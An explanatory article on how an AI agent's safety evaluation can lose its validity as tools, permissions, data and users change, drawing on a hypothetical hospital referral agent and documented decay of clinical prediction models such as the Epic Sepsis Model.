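# Detecting when an AI agent's environment has moved outside the conditions it was tested in

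## What does a safety evaluation assume about the place where an agent will work?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions. It acts through tools, which are outside programs and services such as a database, a browser or a hospital's record system. Before an organisation relies on an agent, somebody usually runs a safety evaluation, which tests whether the agent behaves acceptably under stated conditions. The test happens at one time and in one setting, but the agent then works for months in a setting that keeps changing as vendors update the tools, administrators grant new permissions and a different mix of users arrives. After enough of these changes, the test result is no longer a reason to rely on the agent, even if the agent hasn't changed, and it is hard to notice when this has happened. Hospitals faced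 an older form of this problem with statistical models that predict illness from patients' records, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

A hypothetical hospital agent reads records, drafts referral letters to specialists and books the appointments. For simplicity, it judges urgency only by a warning flag that the laboratory attaches to some blood results. Patients with the flag get an urgent appointment and the rest get an ordinary one. The hospital tested the agent on 1,000 past cases in a copy of its record system. The harm it chose to count was delay, meaning an ordinary appointment for a patient who turned out to need an urgent one, and it would accept up to 30 delays per 1,000 cases. The agent caused 18, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 11 to 28 per 1,000, so it passed even allowing for chance.

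### The validated envelope

The pass covers 1,000 past cases, but the hospital wants to conclude something about next year's patients. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats every safety evaluation as an inference of this kind, with three requirements. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those the system will meet in use, and success must reflect something more general than having learned to pass that test.

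When a harm is rare, a test can be uninformative simply because it uses too few prompts. Kaur calculates that 458 prompts without a single harm shift the odds tenfold towards a harm rate of once in 200 prompts over a rate of once in 100. But when the choice is between once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A sample that is too small is a weakness from the day of the test, whereas test inputs can match real ones well that day and no longer match them three months later. Kaur also points out that a measured harm rate depends on the scoring rule and the way of provoking harm as well as on the model, so it can change even when the model hasn't. By the same reasoning, the 18 delays reflect both the agent and the hospital's set-up.

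The validated envelope is the range of conditions for which an evaluation gives good grounds to expect acceptable behaviour. The older methodological term for this concern is external validity. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, define it as the extension of evidence to the populations, circumstances, times and workflows in which people will use a system. They want regulators to demand explicit boundaries that cover tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. Makers of self-driving cars similarly state an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the system. For the hospital agent, a first attempt at such a statement might look like this.

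| Condition | What held when the hospital tested the agent |
|---|---|
| Tool behaviour | The booking tool reserves the slot and writes to the patient in one step |
| Permissions | The agent can read records, draft letters and book appointments; it cannot cancel them |
| Data | Adult outpatients at one site, of whom 10 in 100 carry the laboratory flag |
| Users | Clerks in two clinics who know the agent's limits |
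| Instructions | The hospital's referral guideline as it stood that month |
| Human review | A nurse reads every letter before it leaves |

The last row matters because a good result may depend on people as well as the agent. If the nurse corrected letters during the test, the result came from the agent and the nurse together, and it doesn't support sending letters unread. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about clinical trials: a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that took part in it. A model that does well alone can also do poorly with users. They cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Participants given a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone.

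A list like the one above also includes only what somebody thought of. The hospital did not test the agent on patients born in February, which nobody thinks matters, or during a strike, which might. An evaluation samples only some conditions, so extending the validated envelope to others requires an argument that the differences are harmless. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose requiring developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, but concede that many of those assumptions cannot currently be well justified. The test itself may also have been unsound. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes internal validity (whether a high-scoring agent is really capable) from external validity, and warns that scoring only outcomes can hide harmful steps on the way to a good result, in which case the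 agent was never inside a validated envelope.

### Distribution shift

Statisticians call a mismatch between tested and real conditions distribution shift, meaning that the data a system now receives follows a different statistical pattern from the test data. If X is an input and Y is the outcome it implies, P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome given the input.

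In the hospital's test, X is whether the record carries the flag and Y is whether the patient needs an urgent slot. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 had the flag, and 80 of those needed an urgent slot. Of the 900 without it, 18 did. So P(flag) was 0.10, and the chance of needing an urgent slot was 0.80 with a flag and 0.02 without one. The 18 patients who were delayed were those who needed an urgent slot but had no flag.

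Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for older people, and 300 patients in 1,000 now carry the flag. A flag still means what it did before. The number of flagged patients who take an urgent slot they did not need rises from 20 to 60, and the number of delays falls from 18 to 14, which is 2% of the 700 patients without a flag.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. Suppose instead that the laboratory switches to a different blood test. The new test still flags 100 patients in 1,000, and 98 patients still need an urgent slot, but only 30 of those 98 are flagged. The chance of urgency given a flag has dropped from 0.80 to 0.30. The other 68 urgent patients get ordinary appointments, which puts delays at more than twice the limit, yet a count of flags would look normal. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in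 Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case in which COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts.

For an agent, the idea applies to actions as well as inputs. If an update makes the booking tool hold a slot until the patient confirms and stop sending the letter, the agent can read the same record and make the same call as before, yet leave the patient uninformed.

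The terms are less settled than these examples suggest. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers had used "covariate shift" in incompatible ways, including for cases where P(Y|X) changes. They apply the term only when the inputs cause the outcome. In medicine, the disease usually causes the symptoms, so they use "prior probability shift" when the disease becomes more or less common but its symptoms stay the same. Other writers call this "label shift".

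Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that joint shifts, in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, were rarer than shifts in only one of them, and wrote that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, hold that joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. Their view seems the safer assumption for a working hospital, since a new clinic brings older patients and probably its own equipment and record-keeping habits. They add that the statistical type of a shift does not reveal its cause. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and the investigators first try to correct for the different mix of inputs. That barely helps, because the two hospitals' monitoring devices give different readings for the same patient. The investigators fix the problem by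 calibrating the measurements.

P(X) is less precisely defined for an agent than for a model that scores one record at a time. Mukundan and colleagues note that in open-ended use the next input depends on users' choices, the model's earlier responses, the interface and the workflow. The hospital agent, for example, reads a calendar filled with its own bookings. Anyone claiming that its inputs have shifted must first decide which process produced the test inputs and why that process is the right comparison.

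### Measuring a model or a monitor

The same few measures can be used to judge both a prediction model and a monitor that watches one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data come from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

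AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. ADNEX scored 0.91. If all its risks were divided by 100, even the most serious case would look safe, but the AUROC would still be 0.91.

Calibration catches that kind of error because it compares predicted risks with how often events occur. This group had 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted, so the model underestimated the overall risk. A calibration slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low, but ADNEX's slope of 0.93 was close to the ideal of 1. Its developers used data from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, while the women in this study joined between 2015 and 2019. The model ranked these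 later patients well, so checking AUROC alone would have missed the underestimate.

Other measures apply when a score is used to trigger an alarm. With the alarm set at a predicted risk of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and missed 20 malignant tumours.

- Recall, the share of real cases that the alarm catches, was 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 414 of 578, or 72%.
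- The false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, was 164 of 460, or 36%.

Precision looks good here because nearly half the tumours were malignant. Suppose a monitor with the same recall and false alarm rate were used on an agent that fails in one case in 100. Over 10,000 cases, it would catch about 95 of the 100 failures and raise about 3,500 false alarms, so fewer than 3 in 100 alarms would be correct. Failures should be rare in a system that has passed a safety evaluation, so a hospital can learn little from a monitor's high recall unless it also knows the false alarm rate.

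A decline in these measures is easier to judge in patient counts than in decimals. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* calculates how a sepsis model trained on records from 2008 to 2010 would perform on 100 intensive-care patients from 2017 to 2019. Compared with its performance on patients from 2008 to 2010, the model would miss one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

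### Environment, system and behaviour

People use "drift" for several things that call for different responses. Environment drift is a change in the system's surroundings while the system itself stays the same, such as the laboratory's new blood test. It is the hardest kind to detect, because the people who tested the agent often neither make the change nor hear about it.

A change in the system voids an evaluation for a simpler reason, which is that the evaluators tested a different system from the one now in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), evaluates it and releases it. The result describes the model until the next update. If a model kept learning from its users, there would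 be no fixed model for the result to describe. The article gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose users occasionally protest when it refuses a request, and usually turn out to have honest reasons. The assistant learns from their satisfaction and refuses less and less, until the original test of refusals no longer describes its behavior.

The remedy for a new version is to identify it and test again, but the customer may be unable to tell that the version has changed. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports an audit of public documentation from 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosting companies). None of them documented the full link from the model in a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach. A hospital could spend weeks looking for a change in its own clinics when the vendor had quietly altered the model or the routing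 of requests.

Memory could count as part of the system or part of its environment. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, include memory features, which are already widely used, among the ways a system's behaviour adapts after release. The Oxford article distinguishes memory from learning, because the weights stay fixed and anyone can delete a stored document. One workable approach is to treat the notes an agent accumulates for itself as part of the system, and the records and guidelines that hospital staff maintain as part of the environment.

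A change in behaviour may have either cause or neither. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, that AI systems commonly give different outputs for the same input, so two runs can differ by chance alone. Behaviour can also stay the same when something has gone wrong. After the laboratory's switch, the agent still gives urgent slots to flagged patients, exactly as it did in the test, and 68 people wait too long because of it.

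### What an alarm can establish

The easiest conclusion to reach is that something has changed, because it doesn't require data on how patients fared. A monitor can compare the last month's records with those from the test, and a rise from 100 to 300 flags per 1,000 will stand out at once.

To conclude that the change matters, somebody has to link it to harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when the running average risk exceeds the level under the original conditions, R₀, by more than a tolerance ε fixed in advance. The hospital's R₀ is 1.8% and its limit is 3%, so ε is 1.2 percentage points. By that standard, the clinic for older people is harmless, with delays at 1.4%, and the new blood test is harmful, with delays at 6.8%. A monitor that counts flags gets both cases wrong, because it raises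 an alarm for the clinic but not for the blood test.

Both errors also occur outside the invented hospital. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) observe in *When to Trust a PFN* that methods which only compare distributions are sensitive to benign shifts, because they don't use correct answers. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), engineers use input drift as a proxy for lost performance even though the two correlate weakly. They do so because the correct answers arrive late or never. The hospital, for example, doesn't learn that a patient needed an urgent slot until weeks after the booking. This delay is called label lag. Some newer monitors try to identify the cause of an alarm. *WATCH* (2025) runs a test on the inputs alongside its main test, and attributes the problem to concept shift if only the main test raises an alarm.

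Whether a change matters also depends on which harm one counts. The clinic for older people reduces delays but triples the number of wasted urgent slots, from 20 to 60, which is a real loss if urgent slots are scarce. The evaluation still holds, because it showed that one flagged patient in five does not need the slot. The hospital could have used that rate to calculate the 60 wasted slots before the clinic opened.

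An evaluation can stop applying before anything has gone wrong, because it provides evidence only about the conditions it tested. Suppose an administrator lets the agent cancel appointments, and for three months it cancels none wrongly. The inputs look the same and the delays stay low. But the test contained no cancellations, so it offers no grounds for trusting the agent with them. Comparing records or counting outcomes won't reveal this gap unless someone has documented what the test covered and checks the new permission against it. Such documentation is often missing. Rao and colleagues list drift detection, performance baselines and reliable correct answers among the unsolved problems of monitoring, and one question from the workshops behind their report was "Were performance baselines established?"

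## How did hospital models fail after changes in workflow, patients and coding?

Hospitals have run statistical models on patients' records long enough to show what happens when the conditions around a model change. The evidence comes from a few failures in live use and a larger number of studies that tested old models on data from later patients.

The best-known failure in clinical use involved the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression that multiplies each fact in the record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score several times an hour for every patient. The University of Michigan's hospital chose to alert staff at scores of 6 or more.

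### A sudden change of patients

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused these alerts. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, it did so because nurses reported a rise in alerts "at levels that felt untenable". *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the alerts spurious.

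*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts using scores collected from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. It aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Weeks after the first COVID-19 case | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
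|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. In the first week after the case, the number of alerts hadn't risen, because the drop in patients offset the rise in alerts per patient. The share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks, but reached 15% in the second week. A hospital that tracked this share could have seen the change about a week before Michigan paused its alerts, if its own figures were similar to the combined ones.

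Wong and colleagues did not check which alerts were correct, so these figures don't prove that the model became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the 3,525 patients who disappeared from the count would never have set off an alert, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%, so about 400 extra alerts a day came from patients who were more seriously ill or whose records resembled those of patients with sepsis.

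Both explanations are plausible. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients in real danger. A sicker mix of patients would be covariate shift, and the changed link between fever and sepsis would be concept shift. The published counts can't separate the two. The distinction may not have mattered much to nurses, since even a correct alert is a burden when nobody has time to answer it. A correct alert could also prompt the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection.

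### Models that were weak before anything changed

Other evidence suggests that the model was already poor before COVID-19. In 2021 Wong, Otles and Donnelly led an external validation, testing it on patients from outside the organisations that supplied the training data. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives their results as an AUROC of 0.63, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Epic had quoted an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Halamka and Cerrato in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*.

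Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found one reason for the discrepancy. They evaluated the model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, varying only the point at which they stopped counting its scores. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they stopped at the moment a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also stopped at the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

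The model's inputs included clinicians' actions, so a score could rise because a doctor had already begun to treat the patient. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians' actions showed that they suspected it before the patient met the criteria. The model's apparent accuracy therefore came largely from flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. About two-thirds of the study period came before the pandemic, and the result can be explained without drift. A hospital that blamed drift would waste time looking for a change that caused it.

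The model's performance also varied between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, though some of that spread may be because teams stopped counting at different points.

Image-reading models have also failed at new sites. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) summarises a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of neural networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Even the networks trained on pooled images from several sites with different rates of pneumonia did not generalise to outside hospitals with different rates again. In related work on hip fractures, Badgeley and colleagues found that a network relied heavily on the scanner's brand and model and on the date of the X-ray order. Its performance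 dropped significantly when they compared patients who matched on those details.

A network like that can do well at its home hospital by recognising the machine that staff use for the most seriously injured patients. It will do worse at other hospitals from the first day, and it could also fail at home on the day the hospital buys a new scanner. The same flaw causes both failures, but the first is a failure of external validity and the second is drift. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to know how the model performed on its own patients before the change. Finlayson and colleagues also cite a rheumatoid arthritis model whose AUROC was 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public hospital. Anyone who compared the first figure with later results from the public hospital would have seen what looked like a steep decline, even though the model might not have changed.

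The results for the original Epic model are partly out of date, because Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the new version as a combination of many decision trees, trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Clinicians saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and the old one had 0.65 to 0.84. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, precision was only 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one.

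To catch that 60%, Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, although the product has the same name at both. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### A change of diagnosis codes

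Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In October 2015, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched from the ninth revision to the tenth, which replaced nearly every code. Any model trained on the old codes now received unfamiliar ones, even though the hospital was treating the same kinds of patients.

Researchers at MIT and a journalist from the health news outlet STAT later measured how such a switch could affect sepsis models. *AI Gone Astray*, by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, used the records of about 50,000 patients treated in intensive care at the Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The team could not obtain commercial models, so they built their own from the inputs that two companies had published. Epic's list has more than 40 items, including diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results, while Dascena's has only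 six vital signs and the patient's age. The team trained each model on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it, without updates, on later patients. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Inputs and type of model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
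| Epic's, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs ended up barely better than guessing. Retraining it without the diagnosis codes raised its final AUROC by about 0.15, which is good evidence that the codes caused most of its decline. When training and testing both mixed patients from all years, including the codes raised the network's score only from 0.783 to 0.787.

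Removing the codes raised the logistic regression's final AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.633, so something else must explain most of its decline. The team identified a change in how staff took samples as a likely candidate. Between the first three-year period and the last, the number of screening tests for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%, and the number of swabs fell by 57%. The study's definition of sepsis requires an order for antibiotics and a sample for the microbiology laboratory at around the same time. As staff took fewer early samples, the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours after admission to 12, so the labels used to measure the models' accuracy were changing too. Clinicians told the team that new hospital acquisitions and partnerships might have changed both the patients and the sampling habits.

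MIT News quotes STAT's conclusion that subtle shifts in data can cause the accuracy of popular algorithms "to plummet over time". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the models it tested were imitations of the commercial ones and went a decade without maintenance. The imitations may also have been unusually fragile. The appendix lists tenth-revision codes for all nine conditions in the Epic imitation, but ninth-revision codes for only four of them. For diabetes, high blood pressure and three other conditions, the model seems to have had nothing to learn from until the switch, when those inputs suddenly became active. A vendor that translated the old codes into the new ones would probably have lost less accuracy.

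Translating the codes would not have solved everything, because some new codes describe a different group of patients than the old ones did. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the time of the switch. In one of every six diagnostic categories, the apparent frequency of the diagnosis immediately rose or fell by more than 20%.

The models existed only in an experiment published in 2022, so nobody noticed this decline as it happened. The public version of the Boston records gives only approximate years, so the results can't show how quickly accuracy fell within a three-year period. The hospital, however, knew the exact date on which its codes would change.

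### A new record system and a live data feed

The same hospital had been through a more drastic change in 2008, when it replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The two systems used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for example, was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. A model that used the raw codes therefore lost its heart-rate input and received an unfamiliar code instead.

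In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012 to predict which patients would die in intensive care. They obtained special permission to see the true treatment dates, which are hidden in the public data. For each test year, they retrained the models on all earlier years. The AUROC of the worst-affected model, a random forest (which averages the answers of many decision trees), fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year.

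Annual retraining did not prevent the failure, because the records from before the switch contained none of the new codes. Most of the models were slow to recover. One type of neural network, designed to handle missing data, began to improve after about two years of new records. Grouping the measurements worked much better. People with clinical knowledge sorted the 181 raw measurements into 68 groups, so that both codes for heart rate counted as heart rate. The random forest's largest drop then shrank from 0.29 to 0.06, and a logistic regression's shrank from 0.13 to 0.01.

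The change causes a drop of 0.29 if nobody translates the codes. A working hospital would probably notice that a model had lost most of its inputs, so the figure is a poor guide to practice. The study's finding about testing is more widely useful. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled the years together, as researchers who used the public data normally did, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82. When they tested it in chronological order, its AUROC averaged 0.76 and varied widely from year to year. In the shuffled test, the model had been trained partly on patients who came after the ones it was tested on, which no hospital can do.

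Test conditions can also differ from live use on the first day, before anything has drifted. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, followed a model at Michigan that estimates each patient's risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. Like most such models, it was built on data from a research database, which received records between a day and a week after staff entered them and after extensive tidying. In live use the model needed data within hours, so the team built a second, faster feed. The two feeds could hold different data for the same patient on the same day, for instance because nurses sometimes enter a measurement late and backdate it.

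The team ran the model live from July 2020 to June 2021 on 26,864 hospital stays, without showing the scores to clinicians. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on research data from the year before. To find out where the difference of 0.011 came from, they waited until the research database had caught up and then extracted the same live year from it. On that version of the data the AUROC was 0.783. The difference therefore splits into two parts:

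- Effect of a year's change in patients and practice: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005, a slight improvement.
- Effect of the live feed: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016, a slight loss.

Both parts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the whole difference runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so it could easily be due to chance. The study is more valuable for its method, which separates a change in the hospital from a fault in the data feed, than for any decline it found. The live feed failed on 10 of 356 days. In 46 stays the two feeds gave very different risk scores, and 41 of those stays included many days on which the live feed had failed. Those patients made up only 0.2% of the total, too few to show up in the AUROC, but their live scores could be badly wrong.

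The model's predicted risks also became less accurate. Ötles and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. It rose from 0.163 to 0.189, mostly because of the passage of time rather than the feed. But the predictions had never worked as probabilities, so the hospital could use them to rank patients but not to tell a patient the chance of infection. Only 0.7% of the patients caught the infection, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.7% would have had a Brier score of about 0.007.

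The live year fell in the middle of the pandemic. The hospital had switched off its sepsis alerts a few months earlier, but this model ranked patients about as well as before, so the same disruption evidently doesn't harm every model in a hospital.

### Changes in behaviour, and a list of causes

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. Changes in technology include new scanners, laboratory tests, codes and record software. Changes in population and setting include new kinds of patient, new clinics and treatments, seasons and epidemics. Changes in behaviour include new payment rules, new habits among staff or patients, revised definitions of a disease and the effects of the AI system itself.

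Changes in behaviour are perhaps the hardest of these to spot, because they involve no new equipment or visible difference in patients. When the US government's insurance programmes introduced new billing categories for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to research cited by Finlayson and colleagues, while the reported death rate among those patients fell. The label covered far more people, who were less ill on average, so a model trained on the old label would have overestimated their risk of death.

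Staff habits can affect a model's output even when the measurements stay the same. In another study on their list, the time at which a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more informative than the result for up to 86% of tests. A blood test ordered at three in the morning suggests that somebody is worried. If the hospital then adds that test to a routine set of orders for every new patient, the model may treat them all as causes for worry. The surgical ink that some doctors use to mark a suspicious mole changed the specificity of a commercial skin-cancer detector (the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone) by as much as 40%.

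A successful model can also distort the records that later models learn from. If doctors act on a warning and the patient recovers, the record shows a high-risk patient with a good outcome, and later models learn that the warning signs are harmless. I.M. Matters (2023) simulated this effect with two models, one predicting kidney injury and the other death. The model for death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after the kidney model had been in use. When both were in use, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how doctors respond. The paper recommends that hospitals record when a prediction influences a decision. Without such records, hospitals cannot distinguish a false alarm from a warning that helped doctors prevent harm.

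The three groups are a good checklist, but a single failure can involve all of them. In the Boston sepsis experiment, the new diagnosis codes were a change in technology, the reduced sampling was a change in behaviour, and the hospital acquisitions that may have led to the reduced sampling were a change in population. Fixing the codes would have addressed only the change in technology.

### How common is decay?

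These cases cannot show how often clinical models decay, because researchers tend to study and publish failures. Measuring the rate would require a list of the models in use and repeated checks on all of them. Three of the studies in this literature also use data from the same Boston hospital, whose records are open to researchers.

The most frequently quoted figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022), which paired datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather with four standard types of model and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of the pairs. This is not a failure rate for clinical tools. Most of the datasets were not medical, and the healthcare ones concerned running hospitals rather than diagnosing patients. The study tested these pairs rather than products that hospitals used and maintained. A model may also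 degrade measurably without becoming unsafe or useless.

Results for clinical predictions are more mixed. The appendix to *AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes two further tests on the same hospital's records over the same years. A neural network that predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for at least three days became less accurate over time, with its AUROC falling from 0.661 to 0.564. One that predicted death in intensive care improved from 0.745 to 0.777. Both used the same inputs, so the difference lay in what they predicted. The length of a patient's stay depends partly on how the hospital manages its beds, which may be why that prediction got worse, though the team did not test this explanation.

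*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also uses the Boston records and finds only slow drift, with a model's average error score rising from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. It attributes this to its choice of robust inputs. That fits the other Boston results, in which models using vital signs or clinically grouped measurements degraded less than those using raw codes.

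Models' ranking of patients by risk also seems to last longer than their calibration. Nestor and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Davis and colleagues that followed kidney injury models over nine years. The models kept separating high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as before, but several types gave increasingly inaccurate risk estimates.

The broadest test of stability is *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre. The team then applied the six models, without updates, to patients from 2018 to 2021 at the first hospital and from 2019 to 2021 at the second. No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year, even during the pandemic.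 Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The team suspected this was because they had identified sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes, which depend on coding habits, and kidney injury from laboratory values.

The AUROCs were all above 0.89, but there are reasons to be cautious about them. Many of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, the company behind the models, and the team tested the models on old records rather than in live use. The team also scored patients at the end of their stay, because the diagnosis codes did not show when an illness began. At Michigan, the Epic model reached 0.87 when researchers counted scores up to discharge, but only 0.62 when they stopped at the onset of sepsis. The German team removed inputs that usually appear only after a diagnosis, which reduces any inflation from late scoring but may not eliminate it.

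At the community hospital, the sepsis model's AUROC stayed stable, but the model would have raised an alert for 17.2% of patients in 2021, up from 11.9% in 2018. The share of patients who had sepsis was 1.7% in both years, so even if the model had caught every case, its precision could have been no higher than 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The increase in alerts began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link it to longer records with more observations per patient. Records also grew longer at the heart and diabetes centre, but the share of patients with a sepsis alert there stayed close to 13%. The researchers found no significant loss of clinical benefit when they weighed correct alerts against false ones, but nurses at the community hospital would have had to answer about 45% more alerts to find the same number of patients with sepsis.

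## Which changes around a tool-using agent can void its safety evaluation?

Changes in technology, patients and people's behaviour caused the hospital failures, and the same kinds of change can undermine an agent's evaluation. A change in the agent's permissions can undermine it too. A sepsis model can only produce a score, however much its surroundings change, but an agent that gains a permission can do things that nobody tested.

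### Tools and permissions

An evaluation assumes that each tool will keep accepting the same requests and having the same effects. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which programs called servers offer tools, each with a description and a list of accepted arguments. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked 515 of these servers across their published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

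To measure the effect on agents, the team had a language model rewrite the tools of 123 servers in similar ways, then gave 12 models 201 tasks on the old and new versions. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding and modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. Newer models have replaced both, and the benchmark measures task completion, not harm. Still, an agent that plans badly with a changed tool is behaving differently from when it passed the test. If the search tool in the invented hospital's record system started returning only the ten latest results, the agent would give an ordinary appointment to a patient whose flag was on the eleventh.

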